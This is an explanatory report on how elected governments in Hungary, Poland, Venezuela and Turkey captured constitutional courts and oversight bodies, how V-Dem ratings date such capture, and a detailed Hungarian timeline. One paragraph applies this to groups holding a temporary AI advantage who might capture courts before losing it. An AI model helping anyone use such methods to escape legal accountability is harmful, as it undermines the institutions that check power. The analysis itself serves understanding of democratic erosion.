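# How long elected autocrats took to neutralize courts and regulators, and whether an AI advantage would last long enough

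## What does it mean to neutralize a court or a regulator?

Since the late 1990s, elected governments in several countries have taken control of the courts and public agencies that could stop them, mostly by passing laws. Hungary, Poland, Venezuela and Turkey are among the best-documented cases. In all four, a party or leader won a competitive election, and some years later the highest judges had stopped ruling against the government on the questions it cared about most. Lawyers and political scientists call this capture, or effective control. A captured court keeps its building, its staff and many of its formal powers. An election commission or a media regulator can also be captured.

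### Courts, councils and oversight bodies

A high court is the court with the final say on whether government acts are lawful or constitutional. In the United States, any court may refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute, and the Supreme Court has the final say. In 1920, Austria gave this task to a single specialized constitutional court. Much of Europe later copied the design, so some countries have both a supreme court and a constitutional court. *The Democratic Self-Defence of Constitutional Courts* (Castillo-Ortiz and Roznai, 2024) includes both kinds by counting any judicial body with the final say on whether legislation is constitutional. This approach is sensible for comparing countries whose courts have different names.

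*(De)judicialization of Politics in the Era of Populism* (Petrov 2022) begins by describing how such a court changes everyday politics. Without judicial review, lawmaking has two sides, government and opposition, and the side with more votes wins. With it, an opposition party that has lost the vote can restate its objection as a breach of the constitution and file a case. The judges may strike down the statute or interpret it in a way that binds every other authority. After enough such rulings, ministers start to draft laws with the judges in mind, so the court restrains them even when nobody sues.

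A judicial council appoints, promotes or disciplines judges, so whoever controls the council can in time decide who sits in the ordinary courts. Sometimes that control also brings influence over the highest court. Turkey's 2017 constitutional amendment gave the president strong leverage over the council that elects members of two senior courts, which nominate candidates for the Constitutional Court.

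Oversight bodies are the non-judicial checks on a government, including prosecutors, audit offices, election commissions, media regulators, ombudsmen, and central banks. They matter because a court can rule only on cases brought to it. If the prosecutor will not investigate a minister and the auditor will not examine a suspect contract, the judges may never see the case.

Any government that wants to escape limits has a motive to weaken these institutions. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland had also seen constitutional courts overturn laws. Orbán sat in parliament in the 1990s while the Hungarian Constitutional Court struck down about two hundred statutes in its first six years. Kaczyński's party governed from 2005 to 2007, and the Polish Constitutional Tribunal annulled its law on media oversight. Both men later lost office. Petrov attributes their subsequent conduct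 partly to what they learned in that period.

Elected autocrats tend to target high courts early because these courts protect other institutions. According to Castillo-Ortiz and Roznai, a government that has weakened the court can undermine other institutions much more easily, and the captured court then helps by approving the government's measures.

### The methods

Sobreira's *How Courts Die* sorts the methods of neutralizing a court by whether they change who sits on it or what it can do.

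The least noticeable way to change a court's membership is to fill vacancies with loyal judges as they arise. The obstacle is usually the appointment rule. Until 2010, a Hungarian parliamentary committee with one member from each party chose the candidates for the Constitutional Court, so the parties had to agree. The new majority gave parties seats on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, and could then choose candidates alone.

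A government that wants to move faster can add seats. This is called court-packing, after Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court from nine members to as many as fifteen. Petrov uses a hypothetical nine-judge court to show why governments combine packing with other methods. Suppose that every new judge is closer to the government than any judge already there. If the government adds six seats, its appointees hold six of fifteen, two short of a majority. If it instead replaces four of the original nine judges, its appointees hold four of nine, one short. If it does both, they hold ten of fifteen, and the middle judge, whose vote decides close cases, is a government appointee.

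To replace judges, a government first has to get sitting judges to leave, and it can do this in several ways. Orbán's government lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Because the most senior judges held the court presidencies, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies at once. Argentine politicians have used impeachment, or the threat of it, since the 1940s. In Turkey, after the coup attempt of 2016, the Constitutional Court expelled two of its own members under an emergency decree. Once loyal judges are in place, a government may extend their terms, a practice that Sobreira, following Patrick Leisure and David Kosař, calls court-hoarding.

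The other group of methods leaves the judges in place and reduces what they can do. Hungary's parliament barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing financial laws. It also abolished the *actio popularis*, a procedure that had allowed anybody to challenge a statute. Poland's parliament raised the quorum for hearing a case from nine judges to thirteen. *The Illiberal Abuse of Constitutional Courts in Europe* (Castillo-Ortiz, 2019) reports that only twelve judges were on the bench at the time. Parliament also required a two-thirds majority for a binding decision, and it made the judges take cases in order of arrival after a waiting period of at least three months, so that a challenge to a new law would go to the back of the queue. A government can also cut a court's budget.

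Finally, a government can ignore the ruling. The Polish government refused to publish several Tribunal judgments, which under Poland's constitution take effect on publication. A government with a supermajority, meaning enough seats to amend the constitution without the opposition, can instead write the law that the judges struck down into the constitution. Hungary's government did this routinely.

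Much of this also works on oversight bodies. In Castillo-Ortiz's account of Hungary, the governing party Fidesz restructured the electoral commission, took over the audit office, the public prosecutors and the judicial council, and dismissed the data-protection ombudsman. A government has reason to strengthen a regulator it controls, and Fidesz expanded the media council's powers over the press only after staffing the council with its own members.

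### Paralysed, compliant or weaponized

Castillo-Ortiz calls the captured constitutional courts of Hungary, Poland and Turkey "inverted courts", because governments use them to get rid of constitutional limits. He quotes the legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski, who wrote that the Polish Tribunal was "not merely paralyzed" but actively helped dismantle constitutional guarantees. Petrov distinguishes more sharply between a paralyzed court and one that actively helps the government. Together, the two accounts describe three conditions.

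A court is paralysed when it cannot decide in time or its decisions have no effect, even though its judges may all be independent. Where an ordinary statute sets the court's procedure, a simple majority in parliament can paralyse it, so this method suits a government that cannot amend the constitution. It is also a stopgap, since no government can keep a court paralysed for ever. Once its own appointees had a majority on the Tribunal, the Polish government no longer needed its procedural obstacles and abandoned most of them.

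A compliant court still hears cases, but the government wins those that matter to it. Such a court is more useful to a government than one that doesn't function, because its approval makes contested laws look constitutional. Orbán's government considered merging the Constitutional Court into the Supreme Court but dropped the idea. Petrov argues more generally that the drawbacks of completely removing a court are too great and that governments don't need to do it. Compliance is rarely total. Castillo-Ortiz uses the word "leverage" to describe governments' influence over judges, and he notes that judges still strike down some government legislation. For Hungary, he relies on Zoltán Szente's study of Constitutional Court votes between 2010 and 2014, which found that most judges voted largely in line with the politics of whoever had nominated them, whatever the subject of the case. A single defeat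 for the government therefore proves little about a court's independence unless one knows what was at stake.

A weaponized court does things for the government that the government could not do, or would rather not do, itself. Such a court can often be recognized by who files the case. In 2017 Poland's justice minister, acting as prosecutor general, asked the Tribunal to rule against the law on the National Council of the Judiciary. The Tribunal did so that June, and parliament then rebuilt the council under much greater political control. In 2019 a group of mostly governing-party members of parliament asked the same Tribunal to review the abortion law, and the judges struck down the most frequently used ground for a legal abortion. Petrov thinks a weaponized court is especially valuable to a government without a supermajority, since friendly judges can reinterpret a constitution that parliament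 lacks the votes to amend.

Judges can also help neutralize their own court by declining to act. After the 2016 coup attempt, the Turkish Constitutional Court announced that it would no longer review emergency decrees, which the government had begun to use often. Castillo-Ortiz offers two explanations, prior influence over the judges and self-protection while the authorities were dismissing and jailing members of the judiciary, but he does not choose between them.

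All three conditions free the government from adverse rulings, but some take longer to bring about. A government can paralyse a court with one statute, whereas it can't appoint a loyal majority until there are enough seats to fill.

### Autocratic legalism

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, whose main case is Hungary, calls it autocratic legalism when leaders use an electoral mandate and formally valid law to dismantle limits on power. Javier Corrales had earlier applied the phrase to Venezuela. Her main claim is that this method is hard to recognize while there is still time to resist it. People have learned from twentieth-century dictatorships to watch for emergency rule, mass arrests and soldiers in the streets, and autocratic legalists avoid all of these at first. They change appointment rules and parliamentary procedure, which few voters follow. For nearly every change, they can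 point to a respectable democracy with the same rule, though that country may have safeguards they left out. Hungary and Turkey both enlarged their constitutional courts while giving them jurisdiction over complaints from individuals. More cases require more judges, so critics had trouble saying whether the government was packing the court or giving it the judges it needed.

Sobreira adds that resistance needs a triggering event. When the damage comes in small steps, which can still follow one another quickly, no single step brings out enough people to oppose it, and those who warn early sound hysterical. He therefore wants observers to judge reforms together and in context. As a counterexample, he cites the Brazilian Congress's decision in 2015 to raise the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 75 to deny President Dilma Rousseff further appointments. This was aggressive politics,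 but it did not put the court under anyone's control.

Some scholars dispute the diagnosis. Adam Czarnota has defended the Polish changes as a turn towards political constitutionalism, the view, with deep roots in Britain, that elected politicians rather than judges should settle political questions. Castillo-Ortiz replies that a government that sincerely held this view would have abolished the judges' power to strike down laws, whereas Poland's government kept that power and used it. This reply seems close to decisive. Castillo-Ortiz also argues that political constitutionalism depends on strong political checks, such as a free press and an opposition able to hold ministers to account, and that these were under attack at the same time.

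Scheppele's claim about detection holds better for the general public than for specialists. Kaczyński said in 2011, four years before his party returned to power, that there would one day be "Budapest in Warsaw". The Polish Tribunal's judges understood the procedural changes well enough to declare them unconstitutional. The government carried on regardless, so early recognition was not enough to stop it, at least in Poland.

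### The four governments

- **Venezuela:** Hugo Chávez, who had campaigned against both established parties, became president on 2 February 1999.
- **Turkey:** The Justice and Development Party (AKP) took office on 18 November 2002 under Abdullah Gül, and its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became prime minister on 14 March 2003.
- **Hungary:** Orbán returned as prime minister on 29 May 2010, with a two-thirds majority in parliament.
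- **Poland:** The Law and Justice party (PiS), led by Kaczyński from outside the cabinet, took office under Beata Szydło on 16 November 2015, with a majority too small to amend the constitution.

A captured court can keep serving the people who captured it after they lose power. Judges serve long terms, and Sobreira notes that loyal judges can obstruct later attempts to restore democracy or hold former rulers to account. But judges do not always stay loyal. Petrov cites both Argentina, where judges deserted weakening governments, and Venezuela, where the Supreme Tribunal defended Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, against an opposition majority in the legislature.

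People with a temporary advantage in artificial intelligence, meaning a lead that gives them power rivals and public institutions cannot yet match, could face the same calculation. They might be a government, a company, or a few insiders with privileged control over a leading developer's systems. If they expect to lose the advantage while the courts are still independent, they have a reason to stay within the law, because those courts could judge them afterwards. That reason weakens if they think they could capture the courts first, which depends on how long capture takes.

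## How can the date of capture be measured?

Measuring how long a capture took requires a date on which it was complete, and specialists disagree about that date even for a single country. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk, 2025) collects the dates that scholars have proposed for Venezuela. Earlier scholars point to the Enabling Law of 2000, which concentrated power in the executive. More recent work stresses a 2004 law that packed the Supreme Tribunal, and also treats 2015 to 2017 as the period when the court abandoned any pretence of independence. Depending on the date chosen, the capture took less than two years, about five, or more than sixteen, counted from Chávez's inauguration.

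Much of this disagreement is about how to define capture. A government gains the power to appoint judges on one day, its judges become a majority on another, and the court may stop resisting before or after either. To compare four countries, researchers must choose one rule for dating capture before they see the results and apply it to all four.

Statutes and appointment records can date capture to the day, but they don't show how the judges behaved afterwards. Expert ratings, which can also supply a date, do describe behaviour, though usually only year by year.

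### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg publishes such ratings for 182 countries. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the project looks for at least five experts for each country and subject, and treats the judiciary as a separate subject. Most of the experts are academics, and at least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem excludes people with close ties to a party or to senior officials. Each expert works alone, picks one of several worded answers for every year, and rates their confidence from 1 to 100.

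V-Dem combines the experts' answers using item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychology and educational testing, instead of simply averaging them, because experts use the same words differently. Two experts may agree that a court gave in to the government in six important cases out of ten, yet one calls that "usually" and the other "about half of the time". The model assumes that each court has, in each year, a true degree of independence *z* on a continuous scale. Expert *r* perceives *z* + *e*, where *e* is an error that tends to be larger for less reliable experts, and gives answer *k* if this perception falls between two personal cut-off points, *c*(*r*, *k*) and *c*(*r*, *k* + 1). V-Dem uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate the court's position and each expert's cut-offs and reliability together. An expert who consistently disagrees with the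 others has less influence on the result.

If experts rate only Hungary, their low scores could mean either that they are harsh or that its courts are bad. To help separate the two, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country, and asks experts everywhere to rate the same short descriptions of invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. Coppedge and colleagues concede that even extensive rating of several countries did not make scores fully comparable across borders, and they apply a further statistical correction. Comparing a court with its own past is safer than comparing it with a court abroad.

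V-Dem estimates a range of plausible values for each year. It publishes the median as the score, with an interval that contains 68 per cent of the probability. The interval is wider when experts disagree or when few have rated the case. Scores typically lie between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average for all countries and years. V-Dem also converts the scores back to the original answer scale, which is easier to read but distorts the distances between scores.

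*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year, including the distant past, and corrects earlier scores as it does so. Version 16, released in March 2026, runs to the end of 2025. V-Dem's *Download the data* page warns that comparing index values between versions can mislead, so a score should be cited with its version number, and a series should come from a single version.

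### The questions about courts

High court independence is the indicator closest to capture. V-Dem asks experts how often, in cases that matter to the government, the high court merely adopts the government's position regardless of its own sincere view of the legal record. The possible answers are 0 (always), 1 (usually), 2 (about half of the time), 3 (rarely) and 4 (never). Capture corresponds roughly to 0 or 1.

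Garoupa and colleagues, who use these indicators to study Venezuela, also describe the answers for several related ones:

| Indicator | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Part of the judicial constraints index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High court independence | 0: the court always adopts the government's position | 4: it never merely does so | Yes |
| Lower court independence | 0: decisions always reflect the government's wishes | 4: they never merely do so | Yes |
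| Compliance with high court | 0: the government never complies with important rulings it dislikes | 4: it always complies | Yes |
| Court packing | 0: a massive, politically motivated increase in judgeships across the judiciary | 3: no politically motivated increase | No |
| Judicial purges | 0: a massive, arbitrary purge of judges | 4: no removals | No |

The judicial constraints index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components (V-Dem 2026): the three marked in the table, compliance with the judiciary in general, and the executive's respect for the constitution. It does not include court packing or purges. If a government adds ten seats to a court, this does not directly affect the index, which will fall only if experts see a change in how judges decide or how ministers treat the courts and the constitution.

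The index can also understate changes in the high court. V-Dem reports that about 41 per cent of the variation in high court independence is unrelated to the other four parts of the index. For respect for the constitution, the share is about 55 per cent. If a government captured the constitutional court but left the ordinary judges alone for years, the index would fall by less than the high court's own score. High court independence is therefore the better measure for dating the top court's capture, though the index better shows how far the damage had spread.

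These indicators detect different kinds of neutralized court. When a government paralyses a court, the independence score can stay high while compliance falls. Once a court is compliant, its independence score drops, but compliance may then recover because the judges issue few rulings that the government would want to defy. A rising compliance score is therefore a good sign only if independence has not fallen. The lowest answer on the independence scale is "always", so the scale cannot distinguish a court that approves whatever the government sends it from a weaponized one that attacks the government's opponents.

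### What V-Dem offers for oversight bodies

V-Dem's coverage is much thinner outside the courts. Its main indicator there is executive oversight, which covers investigators outside the legislature, such as prosecutors, comptrollers and ombudsmen. Experts judge how likely such a body would be to investigate misconduct by executive officials and report against them. One score covers all these bodies, so it cannot show, for example, that a government took the prosecutor's office in its first year and the audit office in its fourth. V-Dem includes this indicator in its index of legislative constraints on the executive, but not in its judicial constraints index.

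V-Dem's clean elections index includes an indicator for the autonomy of the election management body. None of the components of V-Dem's five main democracy indices is specific to audit offices, media regulators or central banks. Several cover the press, including government censorship, harassment of journalists and self-censorship, but these measure what journalists experience. If loyalists take over a media regulator's board and wait before using its powers, the scores may not move until long after the takeover. For most oversight bodies, the date of capture therefore has to come from the legal record.

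### The event date

The date of a court's capture is the day judges chosen by the governing side, under its own rules, become a majority of the sitting judges. On a fifteen-member court with no vacancies, it is the day the eighth such judge takes office.

"Its own rules" means rules that let the governing side choose without the opposition's consent. A judge chosen under Hungary's old cross-party rule does not count towards a captured majority, even if Fidesz proposed the name. A government can also capture a majority by expelling or intimidating the judges who opposed it, and the date when that happens serves equally well. The event date for an oversight body is the day the government's candidate takes over as its single head or, if it has a board, the day the government's appointees become a majority.

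Anyone with the appointment records can check this rule. Other researchers also catalogue events. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) has one category for reductions in judicial independence and another for weakened civil service or integrity institutions. A catalogue like this helps show when an attack began and how many steps it took, but dating capture also requires identifying the step that secured control.

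The rule assumes that appointees side with whoever appointed them. Szente's study of Hungarian votes supports this for 2010 to 2014, but judges in Argentina deserted weakening governments, so it can't be taken for granted. Old judges can also give way before the new ones outnumber them, in which case the event date is too late. And where a parliamentary majority can always choose judges on its own, a party that wins three elections in a row can appoint most of a court without capturing it, and appointment records alone would not distinguish that court from a captured one.

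### The score date

The score date is the first year whose interval lies entirely below the interval for the baseline year, which is the last full calendar year before the government took office (2009 for Hungary and 2014 for Poland). This rule excludes small dips that might be noise.

The first clear loss may still be far from capture, so a second measure, the half-fall year, is useful. This is the first year in which a score had fallen at least halfway from its baseline to its lowest point under the same governing side.

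An invented series illustrates both rules. Its scores are on V-Dem's model scale, and the government takes office at the start of year 1.

| Year | Score | 68 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.0 |

The baseline interval has a lower bound of 1.2. The year 2 interval reaches 1.4, so it still overlaps the baseline. The year 3 interval reaches only 1.1, so the score date is year 3. The eventual fall is 1.6 − (−0.4) = 2.0, and half of it is 1.0, so the half-fall year is the first with a score of 0.6 or less. The score is still 0.7 in year 3, so the half-fall year is year 4.

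The score date depends on how much experts agree as well as on what happened to the court. Suppose the scores stay the same but every interval extends 0.6 either side instead of 0.4. The baseline interval then reaches down to 1.0 and the year 3 interval reaches up to 1.3, so they overlap and the score date becomes year 4. If the intervals extend only 0.2 either side, the score date is earlier, in year 2. A court that experts disagree about will therefore seem to fall later than one they agree about, even if both fell at the same time.

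The half-fall year depends on when the series ends, though not on the intervals. If the data stopped at year 4, the eventual fall would be 1.4, the halfway mark would be 0.9, and the half-fall year would be year 3. If a court keeps deteriorating under a long government, events well after it lost its independence will make its half-fall year later. This matters for Venezuela, where the same political movement stayed in power long after Chávez. The measure also doesn't account for the level of the score, so a court that slips from "rarely" to slightly below it has a half-fall year too. One has to check where the score ended up before calling the fall a capture.

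The score date rule is a fairly lenient statistical test. If nothing had changed, and the errors in two years were independent and equally large, the later interval would still fall wholly below the earlier one about 8 times in 100. Checking several years in a row makes a false alarm more likely. But many of the same experts rate both years, and an expert who is too harsh in one is probably too harsh in the other, so this part of the error cancels out in the comparison. A lasting drop is much better evidence than a single low year.

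### Months, hindsight and sincere agreement

Yearly scores cannot show what happened month by month. V-Dem combines expert ratings within a year by averaging them, weighted by days (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025, *V-Dem Codebook v15*). Suppose a court stands at 3 on the original scale until the end of September, and a new majority takes it down to 1 on the first of October. The year's score is (273 × 3 + 92 × 1) ÷ 365, or about 2.5. That drop may well be too small to count, in which case the score date would fall in the following year, three months or more after the event. V-Dem also publishes a version of the data by exact date, but only some experts supply dates, so its precision is uneven. For captures that took less than two years, only the event date is precise enough to measure their length.

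Hindsight is a harder problem. V-Dem collected its first ratings, which covered every year from 1900 to 2012, between March 2012 and autumn 2013. The experts who rated Chávez's first years in office were looking back more than a decade and knew what had followed. The same applies to the AKP's early years in Turkey. For Hungary in 2010, the gap was two or three years. In Poland, the first full year of PiS government was 2016, and V-Dem released its ratings for that year in April 2017. But V-Dem has kept recruiting experts, some of whom also rate past years, so even the Polish scores may contain some hindsight.

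An expert who knows that a court was eventually captured may treat the first attack on it as the decisive one and so date the capture too early. An expert rating events as they happen may date it too late, because autocratic legalists choose measures that look ordinary, and a cautious expert may wait for a few bad rulings before lowering the score.

V-Dem checks for experts who revise their past ratings in odd ways. Each year it screens between 1,200 and 1,700 active experts and looks closely at fewer than 1 per cent of them for each type of suspicious change. In ten years it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen. This check can catch a careless expert, but it is less likely to catch several careful experts who all remember the past in the same slightly distorted way. Their agreement would raise the model's estimate of their reliability and narrow the interval, even though they shared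 the same error.

The wording of the independence question creates another difficulty. Garoupa and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous court can still support the government, because the judges may find its arguments persuasive. V-Dem is right to allow for this, since otherwise every court that upheld a popular law would look captured. But a government that wants a reliable court will look for judges who already share its views. If it finds enough of them, they can sincerely approve everything it does, and an expert who follows the wording strictly should rate the court as independent. In practice, an expert can't know whether a judge is sincere and will probably be guided by how the judges got their seats. The event date doesn't depend on sincerity, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the scores.

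V-Dem's own comparisons with other measures do little to settle these questions. Coppedge and colleagues report that their index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.85 with the Polity score and at 0.90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights, two older measures of democracy. They doubt the quality of those measures and think few of them match V-Dem's concepts closely enough for a proper test. Worldwide correlations like these can also be high because every source ranks Norway above North Korea, and they would barely change if every source dated the capture of one Hungarian court three years too late.

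### The dispute over expert ratings

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the use of expert ratings more broadly. They collected indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline in democracy that expert-based indices had shown over the previous decade. One possible explanation, they argued, was that coverage of backsliding had made experts gloomier, so they may now give lower scores to conduct they would have overlooked twenty years ago. Little and Meng did not deny that democracy had declined in particular countries.

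V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in the same journal that supposedly objective indicators also involve choices, above all about what to count, and miss much of what modern autocrats do. They also found little evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

For courts, the reply makes the stronger argument about coverage, because election results are a poor guide to judicial independence. PiS captured Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and still lost power after the 2023 election, so an indicator based on whether incumbents lose would have missed the capture. The concern that experts' standards drift over time is harder to dismiss, because the item response model corrects for differences between experts much more easily than for a shift they all share.

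Even so, a general rise in pessimism should lower scores gradually and in many countries, including those whose courts nobody has attacked. It would not explain a steep fall in one country within a year or two of a new government taking office, especially one that coincides with a change in the court's majority. The score date is least reliable where a decline is slow, because a small downward drift could then make the date too early by a year or more. A slow decline that matches no event is weak evidence of capture.

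## How long did it take in Hungary?

By the event-date rule, Viktor Orbán's government captured Hungary's Constitutional Court on 3 April 2013, 34 months after it took office on 29 May 2010. Imre Juhász joined the court that day, which brought the number of judges the governing parties had chosen without the opposition's consent to eight out of fifteen. The government had come within one seat of a majority after 15 months.

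| Date | Step | Full months in office |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Parliament lets the governing majority nominate constitutional judges alone | 1 |
| November 2010 | Parliament takes most budget and tax laws out of the Court's reach | 5 |
| September 2011 | The Court grows from 11 to 15 judges, and five new judges take their seats | 15 |
| January 2012 | The new constitution takes effect, the Supreme Court's president loses his post, the retirement age for ordinary judges falls, and a new office takes over the running of the courts | 19 |
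| March 2013 | Parliament adopts the Fourth Amendment to the new constitution | 33 |
| April 2013 | The government's appointees become a majority on the Constitutional Court | 34 |
| May 2013 | The Court refuses to review the substance of the Fourth Amendment | 35 |

### From the first appointment to the eighth

*Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* (Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2015) dates parliament's change to the nomination rule to June 2010, while *Explaining Authoritarian Populist Behavior in Hungary* (Call, 2023) dates it to July. Either way, the government used the rule at once. On 23 July parliament elected István Stumpf, who had run the Prime Minister's Office in Orbán's first government. It filled the other vacancy with Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist member of parliament.

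The old majority on the Court still ruled against the government. On 28 October 2010 it annulled a retroactive tax of 98 per cent on large severance payments. Fidesz's parliamentary leader introduced a new version of the tax the same day and said the Court's broad role in budgetary matters was no longer appropriate. In November parliament amended the constitution so that the judges could annul laws on the budget, taxes, duties, pensions or customs only on a few grounds, including human dignity, data protection and freedom of religion.

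Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, thinks the restriction on the Court looked like revenge at first but served a longer plan. The government was nationalising private pension funds. If the Court had annulled that measure, the budget deficit would reportedly have reached about seven per cent of national income, instead of the three per cent Hungary had promised the European Union. The government described the restriction as temporary, but the new constitution keeps it in force for as long as public debt exceeds half of national income. The judges could still annul laws on the grounds that remained, and in May 2011 they struck down the second version of the severance tax too. They accepted a third version, which applied retroactively only to the start of the current tax year.

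In June 2011 parliament elected five more judges, who took their seats on 1 September. Together with Stumpf and Bihari, they gave the government seven of the fifteen seats. The government had the votes to create two more seats, which would have given it nine of seventeen, but it waited for two judges to retire instead. Perhaps it felt no need to hurry, since it could amend the constitution whenever a ruling blocked its plans. László Salamon took his seat on 25 February 2013 and Juhász on 3 April, as Bihari and an older judge, András Holló, left the Court.

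The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, lengthened constitutional judges' terms from nine years to twelve. In December 2013 parliament also abolished their age limit of 70, so the government's appointees could stay longer than their predecessors. By November 2014 these appointees held eleven of the fifteen seats.

Parliament also took over the choice of the Court's president, whom the judges had previously elected. It did this by amending the old constitution instead of waiting for the new one. Szente points out that the judges could otherwise have elected their own president for another three years.

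The Fundamental Law also ended the *actio popularis*, the open right to petition the Constitutional Court. From January 2012 an individual could contest a statute only if it had affected them personally, through a constitutional complaint modelled on Germany's. Spuller defends the change in *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*. Many democracies have no such open right, so ending it is weak evidence of capture on its own. It did more damage combined with the new nomination rule, because fewer challenges reached a court whose seats the government was filling.

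### Did the eight judges vote together?

The event-date rule assumes that appointees are loyal, and Szente's study shows how loyal each one was. He calculated how often each judge sided with the government in the 37 rulings between the summer of 2010 and 2014 in which the full Court reviewed the new majority's legislation and at least one judge published a dissent.

| Judge | Chosen by the governing parties alone | Share of rulings on the government's side |
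|---|---|---|
| István Balsai | Yes | 97% |
| Béla Pokol | Yes | 91% |
| László Salamon | Yes | 90% |
| Mária Szívós | Yes | 89% |
| Egon Dienes-Oehm | Yes | 83% |
| Imre Juhász | Yes | 82% |
| Barnabás Lenkovics | No | 78% |
| Péter Szalay | Yes | 73% |
| István Stumpf | Yes | 45% |
| Mihály Bihari | Yes | 25% |

Stumpf was not a reliable eighth vote for the government, although he moved towards it over time. But Lenkovics, whom right-wing parties had nominated under the old cross-party rule, supported it in more than three-quarters of the rulings. Counting the judges who sided with the government more than 70 per cent of the time, regardless of who appointed them, also gives eight. They first sat together on 3 April 2013, the same date that counting by appointment gives.

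Szente's figures are weakened by having to count every judge who published no dissent as a supporter of the ruling, because the Court does not publish its votes and judges who disagree may keep silent. He also considers whether a shared legal philosophy could explain the voting, but finds no consistent method of interpretation in either camp's opinions. He concludes that the judges sincerely shared the politics of the parties that nominated them. That is plausible for the new appointees, some of whom had sat in parliament for the governing parties.

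### Defeats before April 2013

The three rights groups examined 23 important decisions from December 2011 to July 2014 and asked whether each served the government's probable interests. None of the ten decisions before the change of majority served those interests, but ten of the thirteen after it did.

Early on, the Court ruled against much of the government's programme, including penalties for sleeping rough, a definition of the family based on marriage, compulsory voter registration, parts of its media legislation, and a law that made parliament decide which religious communities counted as churches. It also rejected the lower retirement age for ordinary judges, with seven members dissenting. In its 2013 country report *Hungary*, the American watchdog Freedom House credited the Court with "remarkable independence during 2012" but noted that the government often circumvented the rulings.

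The three groups chose the cases themselves, had to judge what the government wanted, and were all critics of its constitutional changes. But a jump from none out of ten to ten out of thirteen is too large for a few debatable choices to explain. Szente, who selected his cases by a fixed rule, also found that rulings became more favourable to the government as its appointees arrived, and that far fewer decisions were unanimous after April 2013.

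The government's control in 2013 was effective but not total. It still lost three of the later cases, which concerned the organisation of the ordinary courts, the transfer of cases between courts, and the limits of criticism of public figures.

### The Fourth Amendment

A government with a supermajority can enact its measures even when the judiciary is still fairly independent. The clearest example is the Fourth Amendment of March 2013, which parliament passed while judges chosen under the old rule still had a majority on the Court. The amendment wrote into the constitution several measures that the judges had recently found unconstitutional, including the definition of the family, parliament's power to recognise churches and the power to punish rough sleeping. It also voided all the Court's decisions from before January 2012, removing two decades of precedent that the judges might have relied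 on.

Its third main provision limited the Court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure when amending the constitution. Kovács and Tóth, both former advisers to the Court, recount in *Constitutional Judges in Emerging Autocracies* that the judges had set themselves the same limit in decision 61/2011. The judges held that they had no authority to review the content of an amendment, because the constitution ranked none of its provisions above the others. Kovács and Tóth argue that this decision removed every obstacle to a complete constitutional overhaul. In December 2012 the judges began to change their minds and wrote that they might examine the content of amendments in certain cases. Parliament passed the provision ruling this out less than three months later.

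In May 2013 the Court refused to review the substance of the Fourth Amendment. Only four judges published dissents, so at least three of the seven chosen under the old rule went along with the decision. The new majority alone does not explain that outcome. The amendment forbade such a review, and an independent court might well have felt bound by it.

Between March and May 2013, the Court lost its precedents, its independent majority and any prospect of reviewing constitutional amendments. The order of these events matters less for measuring how long capture took than how close together they came. Hanelt and Vincze also date the Court's capture to the spring of 2013 in *A Hybrid Judiciary in a Hybrid Regime* (2023).

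### V-Dem's earlier date

V-Dem's judicial constraints index began to fall well before then. Using the 2022 edition of the data (version 12), Call describes one decrease after the changes of 2010 and another large one in 2012, when the Fundamental Law took effect. Call does not give the index's uncertainty intervals, so this account supports a score date between 2010 and 2012 but does not show which year first passes the test of non-overlapping intervals. Even 2012 is before the event date.

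The gap is to be expected, because the index covers much more than the high court. By 2012, Orbán's government had damaged several of the other things the index measures, while the Constitutional Court was still ruling against the government. The index therefore reflected the attack on the courts before the government had captured the Constitutional Court.

The separate score for high court independence should show a different pattern. Experts who followed the question's wording had good reason to rate the Court highly for 2012. The new majority then sat for 273 of the 365 days in 2013, so the sharpest fall should appear in that year rather than in 2014. A steep fall in 2010 or 2011 would suggest that the experts scored those years with hindsight.

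The broader decline went on for another decade. EPICENTER (2026), a network of European free-market think tanks, reports that Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 by 2023, and that judicial independence was among the steepest declines. Because the decline lasted so long, the half-fall year is a poor guide to when the government neutralized the Constitutional Court.

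### The Supreme Court president and the retired judges

Hungary's ordinary courts try civil, criminal and administrative cases. Their highest court was called the Supreme Court until January 2012, when it became the Kúria. Its president at the time, András Baka, had publicly criticised the government's plans for the judiciary. Parliament ended his term three and a half years early when it renamed the court.

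Baka took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in June 2016 that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression. His original term had expired by then, and the court did not reinstate him. Hanelt and Vincze conclude that the court was ill-equipped to deal with this kind of abuse. It could partly remedy the wrong done to Baka, but by the time it ruled, the Kúria had been under new leadership for more than four years.

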